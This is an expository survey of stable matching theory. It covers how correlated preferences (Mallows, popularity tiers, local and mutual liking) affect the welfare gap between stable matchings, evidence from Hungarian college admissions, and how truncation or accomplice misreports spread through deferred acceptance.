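The two versions describe different kinds of market growth. With φ fixed, enlarging the market is like adding people at the bottom of the central order, since the chance of reversing any two existing people does not change. With norm-φ fixed, it is like adding people at random places in the order, which puts more competitors between any two existing people. In an experiment supporting this second reading, Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy drew rankings of 200 alternatives and deleted some of the alternatives at random. The shortened rankings closely resembled rankings drawn at the shorter length with the same norm-φ, but not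 those drawn with the same φ.

A fixed φ therefore suits markets in which new options are worse than the existing ones. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy give the example of published lists of the best smartphones, where a longer list adds weaker phones. A residency match that expands by admitting less sought-after programmes would be similar. If two regional matches of similar quality merge, however, the new programmes rank among the old ones, and a fixed norm-φ describes the market better. The distinction is not always clear. In the football data, the added teams come from the lower division, but the rankings are still closer to the normalised model.

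How a market grows also affects what a vanishing percentile gap means. When a market with φ = 0.5 grows by adding people at the bottom of the ranking, those near the top keep almost the same rivals and realistic partners. Their gaps measured in places hardly change, and the percentile gap shrinks mainly because there are more possible partners.

### Where the proofs weaken

Wang's argument implies that, in at least 99 per cent of markets of 150 with φ = 0.5, everyone is within 23 places of their central position on every list, and partners are within 138 places of each other in the central order, out of a possible 149. With φ = 0.9, the limit for a single list rises to 151 places, more than the market contains, and the related limit on the receivers' average gap, derived from the proposers' displacement, is about 126 places. Under uniform preferences, the actual gap is only about 25 places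 in a market of this size.

In larger markets, Wang's limit on a single list is about 2 ln n/(1 − φ) places, which is small compared with n when 1 − φ is much larger than (ln n)/n. The result therefore still holds if the correlation weakens somewhat as the market grows, for example if 1 − φ shrinks like 1/√n. But at a constant norm-φ of 0.5, 1 − φ is about 5.7/n, so the limit is about 0.35 n ln n places, which exceeds n once each side has more than about 20 people.

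Hoffman and colleagues' proof of exponential growth also assumes a fixed φ. At norm-φ = 0.5 and n = 150, each person reverses two neighbours 49 per cent of the time, so the proof's condition for a cutpoint, which allows no such reversals near the line, almost never holds. Gimbert and colleagues' formula, which is not proved for Mallows preferences, gives about 660 places at φ = 0.5 and more than 10⁷⁰ at φ = 0.9.

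### The gap when norm-φ stays constant

The failure of these proofs does not show that the gap is wide. But Wilson's coupon-collector argument for uniform preferences still works when norm-φ is constant, and in very large balanced markets it leads to the opposite conclusion from Wang's.

In the Mallows model, each proposer's list can be drawn from the top down, with the j-th highest remaining receiver in the central order chosen next with probability proportional to φ^(j−1). With n receivers, the one at the top of the central order is therefore φ^−(n−1) times as likely to be a proposer's first choice as the one at the bottom. If φ is fixed at 0.5, this ratio is about 7 × 10⁴⁴ for 150 receivers. If norm-φ is instead fixed at 0.5 on both sides, the ratio levels off at about 310 as n grows.

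Each receiver who has not yet had an offer therefore gets the next one with probability at least c/n, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on n. As under uniform preferences, the procedure stops once every receiver has had an offer, so the proposers' average rank is at most a constant times ln n, whatever the receivers' preferences.

Next we count the pairs in which the proposer ranks the receiver among his top a names and she ranks him among her top b. The chance that he ranks her in his top a depends only on her place in the central order, and these chances add up to a over all receivers. Similarly, the chance that she ranks him in her top b depends only on his place, and these chances add up to b over all proposers. Since the lists are independent, the expected number of such pairs in the market is exactly ab.

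Let R be the upper bound on the average rank of the proposers' partners. At least three quarters of the proposers have partners they rank 4R or better. The market contains only about n/4 pairs in which the proposer ranks the receiver in his top 4R and the receiver ranks the proposer in her top n/(16R). At least half of the receivers must therefore have partners they rank worse than n/(16R), which is of order n/ln n. If the receivers make the offers instead, the average rank of their partners is at most of order ln n. The receivers' welfare gap therefore grows at least as fast as n/ln n, the same rate as under uniform preferences.

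Uniform preferences are therefore a special case if φ stays fixed, but not if norm-φ does. The behaviour switches from one kind to the other when 1 − φ is roughly of order (ln n)/n.

This argument is of little use for markets of ordinary size, because its constant rises steeply as agreement increases. The upper bound on the proposers' average rank is about 2.9 ln n for norm-φ = 0.8, 54 ln n for 0.5 and 4 million ln n for 0.2. In a market of 1,000, the bound is about 22 places at 0.8 but about 400 at 0.5, which is hardly better than a random partner. The size of the welfare gap in such markets at intermediate levels of agreement remains unsettled.

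### A simulation that could settle the question

Published simulations with normalised Mallows preferences have not measured the welfare gap or the gain from misreporting. *A Map of Diverse Synthetic Stable Roommates Instances* (Boehmer, Heeger and Szufa, 2022) uses 460 markets with 100 people on each side, including 20 for each norm-φ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. For each market, it compares the highest and lowest total rank, summed over both sides, among the stable matchings. The two totals were close in most markets. But this sum can hide the welfare gap, because one side's gains offset the other's losses. In Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example, the total is 12 in all three stable matchings, although each side's gap is as large as possible.

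Boehmer and Boehmer (2024), in *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings*, used norm-φ to add noise to existing preference lists in markets with 50 people on each side. In most of these markets, an average of one to two swaps of adjacent entries per list was enough to make the proposer-optimal matching unstable more often than not. This shows how easily a particular matching becomes unstable, but not how far apart the stable matchings are.

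A direct test would draw balanced markets with, say, 150, 1,000 and 10,000 people on each side, at values of norm-φ from 0.1 to 0.9, and convert each value to φ separately for each size. Two runs of deferred acceptance per market would give both sides' gaps and the share of people with more than one stable partner. The test would not require listing all the stable matchings, the step that makes large Mallows markets computationally demanding to study.

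A second series with φ fixed would separate the effect of size from that of growing agreement. If the gap at a given norm-φ rises roughly like n/ln n between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the uniform model describes incentives reasonably well at that level of agreement. If the gap stays at a few places, Wang's conclusion holds in practice at those sizes, even though the gap must eventually widen. Varying norm-φ separately for the two sides would test whether strong agreement on one side alone keeps the gap small.

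## Kinds of correlation that leave the gap wide, 2010 to 2025

In the Mallows model with a fixed φ, the probability that a preference list reverses two people approaches zero as the distance between them in the central order grows. Preferences can also be correlated in other ways. Some people may be only moderately more popular than others, or people may prefer partners who live nearby or tend to like those who like them. Depending on the pattern, the welfare gap can vanish, stay as wide as under uniform preferences, or be even wider.

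### When popularity varies only within limits

Suppose the proposers have popularity preferences, and half the receivers are twice as popular as the other half. All the proposers are equally popular, so the receivers have uniform preferences. This is a simple example of a *tiered market*, in which each side has a fixed number of popularity levels. Gimbert and colleagues note that Ashlagi, Braverman, Thomas and Zhao studied in 2021 how partner ranks in the two extreme stable matchings depend on popularity when popularity is bounded.

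Wilson's coupon-collector argument still works here. The procedure stops once every receiver has had an offer, and the less popular receivers usually get their first offer last. Each of them gets the next offer with probability 1/(1.5n) instead of 1/n, so the procedure takes about 1.5n ln n offers. With 1,000 people on each side, it takes about 10,200 offers, compared with 7,485 under uniform preferences. By the end, a popular receiver has had about 2 ln n offers and a less popular one about ln n.

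When the receivers make the offers, each offer is equally likely to go to any proposer, and the procedure takes about n ln n offers. Popular receivers make about half as many offers each as the others, because proposers are about twice as likely to accept them. The large-market formulas give these averages:

| Group | Average rank in best stable matching | Average rank in worst stable matching | Gap with 1,000 on each side |
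|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | 1.5 ln n | 1.125 n/ln n | 152 places |
| Popular receivers | 0.67 ln n | 0.5 n/ln n | 68 places |
| Less popular receivers | 1.33 ln n | n/ln n | 136 places |
| Everyone, uniform preferences | ln n | n/ln n | 138 places |

Popularity halves a receiver's gap, but every group's gap still grows like n/ln n. The proposers' gap is even wider than under uniform preferences.

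The same reasoning applies whenever no proposer favours one receiver over another by more than a fixed factor C. The proposers' best average rank is then at most about C ln n, so by the counting argument from the previous section, the receivers' worst average rank is at least of order n/ln n. Limiting popularity in this way can change the constants but not the rate at which the gap grows.

### A trade-off that holds in every stable matching

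Ashlagi, Braverman and Zhao (2023), in *Welfare Distribution in Two-sided Random Matching Markets*, let participants score the same partner differently. Each participant gives every possible partner a score based on observed characteristics, and draws a preference list with probabilities proportional to the scores. One proposer may give high scores to musicians and another to farmers. The main restriction is that each participant's highest score is at most a fixed multiple of their lowest, however large the market.

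For each possible couple, the model multiplies the scores that the proposer and receiver give each other. These products form a table with a row for each proposer and a column for each receiver. One can always scale the table, using one factor per participant, so that every row and column adds up to 1. Ashlagi, Braverman and Zhao call this factor the participant's *intrinsic fitness*, although a smaller number means a more competitive participant. If everyone on a side uses the same scores, a person's fitness is 1 divided by the score they receive.

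Their theorem is about each participant's partner rank divided by that participant's fitness. With high probability, these scaled ranks approximately follow an exponential distribution on each side, in all stable matchings at once. For example, if 30 per cent of the proposers have a scaled rank above some level, about 9 per cent have one above twice that level. The product of the two sides' average scaled ranks should also be about n, which extends Pittel's law of hyperbola to these markets. In the two-tier example, the product of the unscaled average ranks is 1.125n in both extreme matchings.

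The theorem describes the curve on which the stable matchings lie but not how far apart its ends are. The coupon-collector argument supplies that distance by showing that each side's average is at most of order ln n when that side proposes.

These markets also lack the assortative matching that Wang found in the Mallows model. The entries in the scaled table are roughly each couple's chance of matching before anyone draws a list, and with common scores every entry is 1/n. Suppose popular people on both sides have scores twice as high as everyone else's. Two popular people are each twice as likely to put the other near the top of their list. But each also gets a partner about half as far down the list, so they are twice as hard to attract, and the two effects cancel. Popular people therefore get partners who are higher on their own lists, but no more popular than other people's partners.

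Ashlagi, Braverman and Zhao also find evidence that the number of stable matchings grows more slowly than exponentially. These markets therefore have wider gaps but fewer stable matchings than large Mallows markets with a fixed φ.

### Local preferences

One extra participant removes most of the gap under uniform preferences, because proposers throughout the market can turn to whoever is left unmatched. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) inferred that any matching market is likely to have a small *core* (in these markets, the set of stable matchings). But the extra participant's effect depends on rejection chains that can reach the whole market.

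Rudov (2024), in *Fragile Stable Matchings*, describes a market in which everyone in Los Angeles and New York prefers anyone in their own city to anyone in the other. If New York has one stable matching on its own and Los Angeles has two, the combined market also has two, because nothing that happens in New York can rule out either of the Los Angeles matchings.

A larger version has 100 towns, each with 100 proposers and 100 receivers. Everyone prefers all the locals to all outsiders and has uniform preferences among the locals, so each town is a separate market with an average gap of about 17 places. If one more receiver joins the first town, she removes most of the gap there, but the other 99 towns keep theirs. A proposer from another town would approach her only after every receiver in his own town had rejected him, which cannot happen while everyone there reports honestly, because his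 town has as many receivers as proposers.

A chain that starts with a rejection in one of those towns must likewise go through every receiver in the town before it can reach the extra receiver, so it has many chances to return to the receiver who started it. The gap would close everywhere in the divided market only if each town had its own surplus.

The towns also limit the size of the gap, which would average about 1,080 places in a balanced market of 10,000 without them. A gap of 17 places equals 17 per cent of the local partners, who are the only realistic choices, though only 0.17 per cent of all possible partners. About four in five receivers in a balanced town could gain by truncating their lists, according to the (ln n)² formula.

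Real neighbourhoods overlap, and some people have distant contacts. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz captured both features in the *small-world* network they introduced in 1998, where most links join neighbours and a few join people who are far apart. Rheingans-Yoo (2024), in *Large random matching markets with localized preference structures can exhibit large cores*, studied a matching market based on this kind of network. Participants had substantial scope to gain by misreporting, even when the market was large and the two sides were unequal. This scope corresponded directly to the size of the core and to the differences in welfare between stable matchings.

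Rheingans-Yoo concludes that size and imbalance may not fully explain why real markets have small cores. The result implies that a surplus of participants somewhere in a market is weak evidence that the gap is small everywhere. Because it concerns a theoretical model, it does not show that a real market with local preferences has a wide gap.

### College places with and without funding in Hungary

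Hungarian university applicants rank combinations of a study programme and its financial terms. One applicant may put economics with a state-funded place first and economics with tuition fees second. Another may list only state-funded places. Some applicants rank the two versions of a programme next to each other, so preferences are correlated within a single list.

Biró, Hassidim and colleagues (2020), in *The Large Core of College Admission Markets*, a study that appeared in a journal in 2025, show how such preferences can create additional stable outcomes. Suppose a college has one funded place and one place with fees, and ranks a rich student above a poor one. The rich student prefers the funded place but would pay. The poor student can come only with funding. There are two stable outcomes:

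- The rich student gets the funded place, the poor student gets nothing and the place with fees stays empty.
- The rich student pays fees and the poor student gets the funded place.

The second outcome would be unstable if the two places belonged to separate colleges, because the funded place would go to the rich student. But a single college controls both places, and it prefers keeping both students to moving the rich one to the funded place and losing the other. The first outcome is stable because the rich student will not give up her funding.

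Both versions of deferred acceptance produce the first outcome, which gives the funding to the higher-ranked student. The two students disagree about which stable outcome is best, and the outcomes admit different numbers of students. Neither could happen in the simpler markets of the earlier sections, where all the proposers prefer the same stable matching and the same people have partners in every stable matching.

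To measure how much this matters in practice, Biró and colleagues used the lists of 108,854 applicants from 2007. The clearinghouse treated the funded and fee-paying places in each programme as separate programmes and ran deferred acceptance with the programmes proposing. The researchers' reconstruction matched the actual result for all but 3.2 per cent of applicants. They compared it with the result when applicants propose, and with a stable outcome that allocates funding differently.

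To find that outcome, they swapped the funded and fee-paying versions of a programme on the lists of applicants who had ranked the two consecutively. They then ran applicant-proposing deferred acceptance and checked whether the result was stable for the original lists. If it was not, they undid some of the swaps and tried again.

| Compared with programmes proposing | Applicants propose | Funding reallocated |
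|---|---|---|
| Applicants who do better | 8 | 4,798 |
| Applicants who do worse | 0 | 4,260 |
| Applicants who gain a place | 0 | 2,121 |
| Applicants who lose their place | 0 | 563 |
| Total admitted | 84,130 | 85,688 |

The ordinary comparison between the two directions of deferred acceptance thus shows almost no gap, as in the American residency match. Reallocating the funding affects 8.3 per cent of applicants and admits 1.9 per cent more. Most of those who do worse, 3,023 of the 4,260, keep their programme but have to pay for it. Of those who do better, 6.0 per cent come from disadvantaged backgrounds, compared with 2.5 per cent of those who do worse.

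Finding the stable outcome that admits the most students is NP-hard, so Biró and colleagues treat their increase in admissions as a lower limit on the possible increase.

#### Who could gain in the Hungarian market

If the submitted lists were honest, only the eight applicants who do better when applicants propose could have gained from a false list under the procedure used in 2007. Biró and colleagues tested whether strategic lists could explain such a small number by adding places in six more programmes to each applicant's list and putting all the entries in random order. Over 100 such trials, an average of 7.1 applicants could have gained.

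Colleges have more to gain. In *Need vs. Merit*, an earlier version of the study, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2017) found that colleges could manipulate deferred acceptance substantially, even in large markets, by giving funding to students who need it instead of those with the best scores. In the Hungarian data, a programme with spare fee-paying places that did this alone would admit 3.6 more students on average.

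To do so, a college must know who would come without funding. If it relies on the submitted lists, strong applicants have a reason to pretend they cannot pay. Biró and colleagues suggest using independent information about family finances, such as the federal aid forms that American students submit.

The large set of stable outcomes depends on applicants differing in how they rank funded and fee-paying places. In 2007, 51 per cent of applicants listed only funded places, while 15.5 per cent ranked the funded and fee-paying versions of some programme consecutively. Biró and colleagues proved that a mixture of this kind keeps the share of affected students above a positive constant as the market grows. If every student treats the two versions as near-perfect substitutes, all stable outcomes admit the same students. If students draw a short list of funded and fee-paying places at random, so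 that they rarely list both versions of a programme, nearly everyone has the same result in every stable outcome. In the Israeli match for master's degrees in psychology, where most applicants care little about funding, reallocating the funding did not increase the number of students admitted.

### When people like those who like them

In the models discussed so far, the two sides draw their lists independently, so a proposer's opinion of a receiver does not help predict her opinion of him. Shared interests could make liking mutual, while people who pursue only those who avoid them would produce the opposite pattern. Research into welfare under correlated preferences has relied largely on simulation studies, and Wang cites Boudreau and Knoblauch's *Marriage Matching and Intercorrelation of Preferences* (2010) as an example. The two extreme cases are simple enough to solve without simulation.

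If each possible couple has a random compatibility score and both members rank their partners by it, there is only one stable matching, so the welfare gap is zero. The couple with the highest score are each other's first choice, so every stable matching pairs them. Once they are removed, the same is true of the couple with the highest remaining score, and so on. With 1,000 people on each side, both sides get an average rank of about 6. Under independent uniform preferences, one side can get a rank that good only if the other side gets a worse one.

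In the opposite case, whenever a proposer ranks a receiver k-th from the top, she ranks him k-th from the bottom. Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example has this pattern. Each receiver is the first choice of exactly one proposer, so when the proposers make the offers, they all get their first choices and the receivers all get their last. The reverse happens when the receivers make the offers, so everyone's gap is n − 1 places, the largest possible.

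Whether liking is mutual or opposed, each person's list can be uniformly random on its own. With 1,000 people on each side, the average gap is 0 places if liking is mutual, about 138 if the two sides' lists are independent, and 999 if liking is opposed. Data on how much members of the same side agree could not distinguish these three markets.

*Mutually best* preferences, under which everyone is the first choice of their own first choice, also produce a single stable matching, but preferences close to this condition may still leave a wide gap. *Almost mutually best in matching markets* reports that natural measures of the distance from the condition do not generally limit the size of the core. For example, consider a market in which each proposer mᵢ and receiver wᵢ rank each other first, each wᵢ ranks the next proposer, mᵢ₊₁, second, and mᵢ₊₁ ranks wᵢ last (m₁ follows mₙ). If every receiver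 swaps her top two choices, the matching that gives all receivers their new first choices is stable, and it gives all proposers their last choices. One swap per receiver has increased the proposers' gap from 0 to n − 1 places, while each receiver's gap is only one place. The paper also reports that local measures of distance do give limits when tastes vary in a way described there as horizontal heterogeneity.

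Gimbert and colleagues studied a weaker form of mutual liking. A proposer and a receiver assign each other the same popularity score, but each person's preference list is drawn independently at random using the scores they assign. The expected number of stable couples is at most n(1 + ln n), the same limit as when all the receivers share the same scores. The proof bounds a receiver's expected number of stable partners by 1 + ln n plus a term that is positive if she gives her best stable partner a higher score than her worst. Summing these bounds over the receivers gives one limit on the number of stable couples, and summing the corresponding bounds over the proposers gives another. Because the scores are mutual, the extra terms cancel when the two limits are averaged. The result limits how many stable partners people have on average, but not how many places separate those partners on a person's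 list.

### Does the number of close substitutes explain the gap?

These differences may arise because the gap depends on how many partners a person regards as close substitutes. This is an inference from the results above, not a theorem from any of the works. To test it, we can count two people as close substitutes for a participant if, before she draws her list, the odds that she prefers one to the other are at most 4 to 1 in either direction.

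In the Mallows model, a person in the middle of the central order has four close substitutes when φ = 0.5, two on each side, and 36 when φ = 0.9, however large the market is. If norm-φ is fixed at 0.5, these substitutes extend over about 36 per cent of the order in each direction, so their number grows in proportion to n. Under uniform preferences or in the two-tier market, everyone on a side of the market is a close substitute for everyone else on that side.

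| Market | Close substitutes for one person | Receivers' average gap | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform preferences, balanced | n − 1 | about n/ln n | yes |
| Two popularity tiers, balanced | n − 1 | about 0.75 n/ln n | yes |
| Balanced towns of 100 | 99 | about 17 places | yes |
| Mallows, φ = 0.5, 1,000 on each side | at most 4 | roughly 0.1 places | yes |
| Uniform preferences, one extra proposer | about n | about 1 place | no |
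| Mutual compatibility scores | n − 1 | 0 places | no |
| Opposed rankings | n − 1 | n − 1 places | no |

The explanation works for balanced markets in which the two sides draw full preference lists independently. Theorem A of Gimbert and colleagues supports part of it, because the condition that keeps the theorem's limit finite also restricts how many close substitutes a person has. But the theorem does not show that having many close substitutes always produces a wide gap.

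An extra participant can close the gap without changing how anyone ranks their possible partners, so the count must be combined with information about who stays single and which rejection chains can reach them. This is especially important in local markets, where surplus participants can close the gap only for people within their reach.

Correlation between the two sides' preferences is a more serious problem for the explanation. Mutual rankings give the smallest possible gap and opposed rankings give the largest, even though the count is the same in both cases. Close substitutes create room for a gap only if the alternatives a receiver prefers are not also the proposers who most prefer her.

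The Hungarian data fit only in part. Reallocating funding requires some applicants who see funded and fee-paying places as close substitutes and others who will come only with funding. If all applicants saw the two kinds of place as close substitutes, the number admitted would be the same in every stable outcome. How much people differ in what they treat as substitutes can therefore matter as much as the average number of substitutes they have.

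## How one misreport spreads to other participants, 2018 to 2026

A receiver who misreports her preferences under deferred acceptance changes other people's partners as well as her own. In Gale and Shapley's three-by-three example, receiver w1 listed only her first choice, and all three receivers got their first choices. Where the welfare gap is wide, a single misreport can have the same effect across a whole market.

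An optimal truncation produces a matching that is stable for the true lists, so no receiver does worse, and no proposer does better, than under honest reporting.

### One strategic receiver in a large market

Kupfer (2018), in *The Instability of Stable Matchings*, studied uniform preferences when one receiver sees all the lists and truncates hers optimally while everyone else is honest. Kupfer proved that under deferred acceptance the receivers' expected average rank is then at most of order (ln n)⁴, compared with about n/ln n when everyone is honest. The same bound holds for every other stable procedure, because deferred acceptance gives the receivers their worst stable matching for the submitted lists.

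The limit is too loose to be useful for ordinary markets. With 1,000 people on each side, (ln n)⁴ is about 2,300, but each list has only 1,000 names. Kupfer therefore simulated markets with between 100 and 10,000 people on each side, running 100 markets of each size. The effect was stronger than the theorem guarantees, and Kupfer conjectured that the true average is of order (ln n)². About half the receivers got their best stable partner, although only one receiver had misreported.

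### When the best offer comes

In November 2026, Kupfer proved that when one receiver misreports in a large market, the receivers' expected average rank is close to (ln n)² and the proposers' is close to n/(2 ln n). In the rejection run used in the proof, the strategic receiver gets about n/ln n offers. The best offer comes from her best stable partner and is equally likely to arrive at any point in the sequence, because her list is random and does not affect who proposes to her.

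Suppose a receiver truncates her list so that the first offer she accepts is the J-th she receives. The procedure then continues until that offer and ends there. Offers go to random receivers, so by then each receiver has had about J offers and the n proposers have made about nJ in total. The average rank of the proposers' partners is therefore about J, and by Pittel's law of hyperbola, the average rank of the receivers' partners is about n/J.

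In a market of 1,000, the strategic receiver gets about 145 offers, and the outcome depends on which one is the best:

| Place of the best offer | Chance that it comes this early | Proposers' average rank | Receivers' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 10% | 15 | 67 |
| 36th | 25% | 36 | 28 |
| 72nd | 50% | 72 | 14 |
| 145th | 100% | 145 | 7 |

If everyone is honest, the proposers' average is about 7 and the receivers' about 145.

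J averages half of n/ln n, which gives the proposers' expected rank. The receivers' expected rank is the average of n/J, which depends heavily on the markets where the best offer comes early. With K offers, the average of 1/J is about (ln K)/K. Multiplying by n and setting K to n/ln n gives about (ln n)².

Kupfer also found that, as the market grows, the proposers' average rank divided by n/ln n and the receivers' average rank divided by ln n tend jointly to U and 1/U, where U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The receivers' average is therefore below 2 ln n in half of all markets, but above 10 ln n in one out of ten. With a million people on each side, the receivers' average has a median of about 28 places and a mean of about 191, compared with the 72,400 places they can expect when everyone is honest.

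The mean approaches (ln n)² slowly. In a market of 1,000, (ln n)² is 48, but the formula n/J gives too high a value when the best offer is among the first seven, since even honest receivers average about 145. Capping the formula at 145 gives a mean of about 27, close to ½(ln n)², or 24, which Kupfer's informal argument suggested in 2018.

The same reasoning roughly explains the simulations in which half the receivers got their best stable partner. When the procedure stops, another receiver has had about J of the roughly n/ln n offers she could ever get. The chance that her best offer is among them is about U, which averages one half.

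### What the other receivers can still gain

One misreport usually leaves several stable matchings for the submitted lists, and the strategic receiver has the same partner in all of them. The probability that only one stable matching remains tends to zero as the market grows. In the median market, the misreport reduces the other receivers' average gap to about ln n places. With 1,000 people on each side, that is 7 places, compared with 138 if everyone is honest. In half of large markets, however, the receivers' average rank is still more than twice what it would be in the receiver-optimal matching.

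A second receiver has much less reason to misreport than the first, because she benefits from the first receiver's truncation without taking the same risk of ending up single.

The strategic receiver can help the others without full information. If she lists k names, she gets her first acceptable offer after about n/k offers on average, and by then the other receivers typically have partners ranked near k. In a market of 1,000, the best list for an uninformed receiver has about 39 names, so her caution limits how much the others gain. With about √n names, or 32, both sides end up near the compromise where their average ranks are equal, apart from logarithmic factors.

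If a receiver lists too few names and stays single, the other receivers do even better. The market then works as if it had one fewer receiver than proposers, and the remaining receivers get partners they rank about 7th on average. But a receiver who cares mainly about being matched at all may report her full list, and then nobody else gains.

Kupfer expected the 2018 result to extend to markets where some receivers are more popular than others, if the differences are limited, but did not prove it.

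### How many receivers it takes to reach the other extreme

Ndiaye, Norin and Vetta (2020) asked in *Descending the Stable Matching Lattice* how many receivers must misreport to produce the receiver-optimal matching. Each of these receivers refuses everyone except her best stable partner, and all other participants report honestly.

The group must include at least one receiver from each rotation that leads directly to the receiver-optimal matching. If it has no receiver from one of these rotations, the matching just before that rotation already gives every member of the group her best stable partner, so deferred acceptance goes no further.

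Ndiaye and colleagues illustrate this with a market of eight people on each side and 23 stable matchings. Three final rotations involve w1 and w2; w3, w5 and w8; and w4, w6 and w7. One receiver from each group is enough. Running deferred acceptance on their lists gives these totals:

| Receivers who hold out | Sum of receivers' ranks | Sum of proposers' ranks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 8 |
| w1 | 25 | 34 |
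| w1 and w3 | 16 | 41 |
| w1, w3 and w4 | 10 | 45 |

The first misreport already closes 24 of the 39 places between the receivers' two extremes.

Under uniform preferences, the smallest sufficient group has about ½ ln n members on average, with an error of order ln ln n. That is roughly three or four receivers in a market of 1,000 and seven in a market of a million. Kupfer conjectured in 2018 that the number was of order ln n.

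To find the average, Ndiaye and colleagues worked at the proposer-optimal end, where, by symmetry, the rotations behave the same way. Suppose each proposer loses his partner, finds the next receiver who would accept him, and points to that receiver's partner. A rotation is a cycle of these pointers. If everyone pointed at random, there would be about 1/k cycles of length k on average, as long as k is well below √n. Summing 1/k for k up to √n gives about ½ ln n. Most of the proof shows that the real pointers, which depend on earlier offers, behave nearly as if they were random.

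A small group of receivers is enough only if it includes the right ones. With a probability that does not tend to zero as the market grows, one of the final rotations involves just two receivers. A randomly chosen half of the receivers would include neither of them about a quarter of the time. A random group must therefore include nearly every receiver to succeed with high probability.

Shen and colleagues also proved that each group of strategic receivers has only one outcome from which no subgroup can gain by deviating, so its members have no conflict over which equilibrium to choose.

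### Why the effect stays local under Mallows preferences

When φ is fixed below 1 on both sides, one misreport should affect only a small part of the market. This is an inference from the block structure that Hoffman and colleagues found, not a published theorem.

When w truncates her list optimally, deferred acceptance produces the matching that is best for the proposers among the stable matchings that give w her best stable partner. Any stable matching of one block can be combined with any stable matching of the others, so this requirement restricts only w's block. Every other block keeps the stable matching that is best for its proposers, and only people in w's block can get different partners.

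The blocks do not get longer as the market grows, so the number of people affected typically stays small. The market of randomly swapped neighbours is the simplest example. If a group of four has two stable matchings, a truncation by one receiver gives both receivers in the group a partner one place higher on their lists and both proposers a partner one place lower, without changing anyone else's partner.

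Reaching the receiver-optimal matching then takes many misreports, because at least one receiver must misreport in every block with several stable matchings. The required number grows in proportion to the size of the market. In the swapped market with 1,000 people on each side, it is 62.5 on average. For Mallows preferences with φ = 0.5 on both sides, it would be about 25, based on the rotations that Brilliantova and Hosseini counted, if nearly all of them are independent. About 25 receivers would then have to misreport to improve receivers' average partner rank by roughly 0.1 places, whereas three or four can improve it by about 138 places under uniform preferences.

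The same argument applies to the separate towns discussed earlier, where a misreport can close the gap in the town where it occurs but leaves the other towns unchanged. The argument does not apply if φ approaches 1 as the market grows, because the blocks may then become long.

### Help from the other side

A proposer cannot get himself a better partner by misreporting, but he can get one for a receiver. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2022), in *Two for One & One for All*, call a proposer who does this an *accomplice*. He helps only if he does not end up with a worse partner himself, so he keeps the one he would have had by reporting honestly.

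The following market, from Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak (2025), in *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets*, shows how this works:

| Proposer | List, best first | Receiver | List, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w2, w1, w3, w4, w5 | w1 | m1, m3, m2, m4, m5 |
| m2 | w1, w2, w3, w4, w5 | w2 | m2, m1, m3, m4, m5 |
| m3 | w1, w3, w4, w2, w5 | w3 | m3, m1, m2, m4, m5 |
| m4 | w4, w5, w1, w2, w3 | w4 | m5, m3, m1, m2, m4 |
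| m5 | w5, w4, w1, w2, w3 | w5 | m4, m1, m2, m3, m5 |

If everyone is honest, each proposer is matched with the receiver who has the same number. This leaves w4 with m4, her last choice. He is the only one who proposes to her, so if she must submit a full list, reordering it cannot help her.

Now suppose m3 moves w4 to the top of his list. w4 drops m4 for him, m4 proposes to w5, and w5 drops m5. Then m5 proposes to w4, who drops m3 for him. In the end, m3 is back with w3, w4 and w5 have their first choices, and m4 and m5 get their second choices instead of their first.

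An accomplice who only moves receivers up his list, and is no worse off for it, never creates a new stable matching. The welfare gap therefore limits how much a receiver can gain from his help, just as it limits what she can gain alone. His help is useful mainly where receivers cannot truncate their own lists. In the example, w4 could get m5 without help by listing only him.

*Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (2020) compared manipulation through an accomplice with receivers reordering their own lists, using 1,000 simulated markets with 20 people on each side and uniform preferences. No market had more than ten receivers who could gain by reordering, but one had sixteen who could gain through an accomplice. No market had exactly one receiver who could gain this way, which fits the theory because moving to another stable matching improves the partners of at least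 two receivers.

An accomplice can also harm receivers if he moves someone down his list. Suppose m3 moves w4 to the top and also puts w1 below w3. He no longer approaches w1, so m1 and m2 keep their first choices, w2 and w1. This gives w1 her third choice instead of her first, and w2 her second. The matching is unstable for the true lists, because m3 and w1 prefer each other to their partners. So w1 has a reason to ask m3 to tell the truth. Once he does, w4 has a reason to ask for his help again, and the two requests can alternate forever.

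Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak proved that this cannot happen if the accomplices start from honest lists and only move receivers up. After at most n² changes, the process reaches an equilibrium in which no accomplice can help his receiver further without harming himself. The resulting matching is stable for the true lists, so no receiver has lost and no proposer has gained.

### Equilibria at different levels of agreement

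The same paper simulated these equilibria with 30 people on each side, using 500 markets for each combination of φ values. It also simulated equilibria in which receivers reorder their own lists. The table shows how many places the best-off receiver gained when both sides had the same φ. The norm-φ values follow from the formula for expected inversions.

| φ on both sides | norm-φ | Gain through accomplices | Gain by reordering own lists |
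|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 16.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 5.1 | 17.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 9.8 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 16.5 | 17.2 |

The gains through accomplices rise as agreement weakens, as the theory predicts, and also depend on which side agrees. With φ = 0.2 for the proposers and 1 for the receivers, the best-off receiver gained 7.3 places, but with the values swapped she gained only 2.3. The gain is smaller when receivers largely agree because each ranks her realistic partners close together.

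The row for φ = 0.8 covers an intermediate level of agreement, which most earlier simulations skipped. The best-off receiver still gained more than half as much as under uniform preferences. But this figure is for only one receiver in a small market, so it does not show the average gap.

The gains from reordering are hard to reconcile with the theory. These equilibria are also stable for the true lists, so no receiver can gain more than her personal gap. With φ = 0.2, people reverse two candidates five places apart only about once in 800 comparisons. Stable partners 17 places apart on one list should therefore be very rare, yet the reported gain is nearly as large as under uniform preferences.

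Hosseini and colleagues reported a second puzzling result for markets of 5 to 50 people on each side with uniform preferences. The proposers lost more places in equilibrium than the receivers gained, and this net loss grew with the size of the market. Under Pittel's law, matchings between the proposer-optimal and receiver-optimal extremes have lower total ranks than either extreme, so a move from the first towards the second should reduce the total. In the median case of Kupfer's result for 1,000 people on each side, the proposers lose about 65 places on average while the receivers gain about 131.
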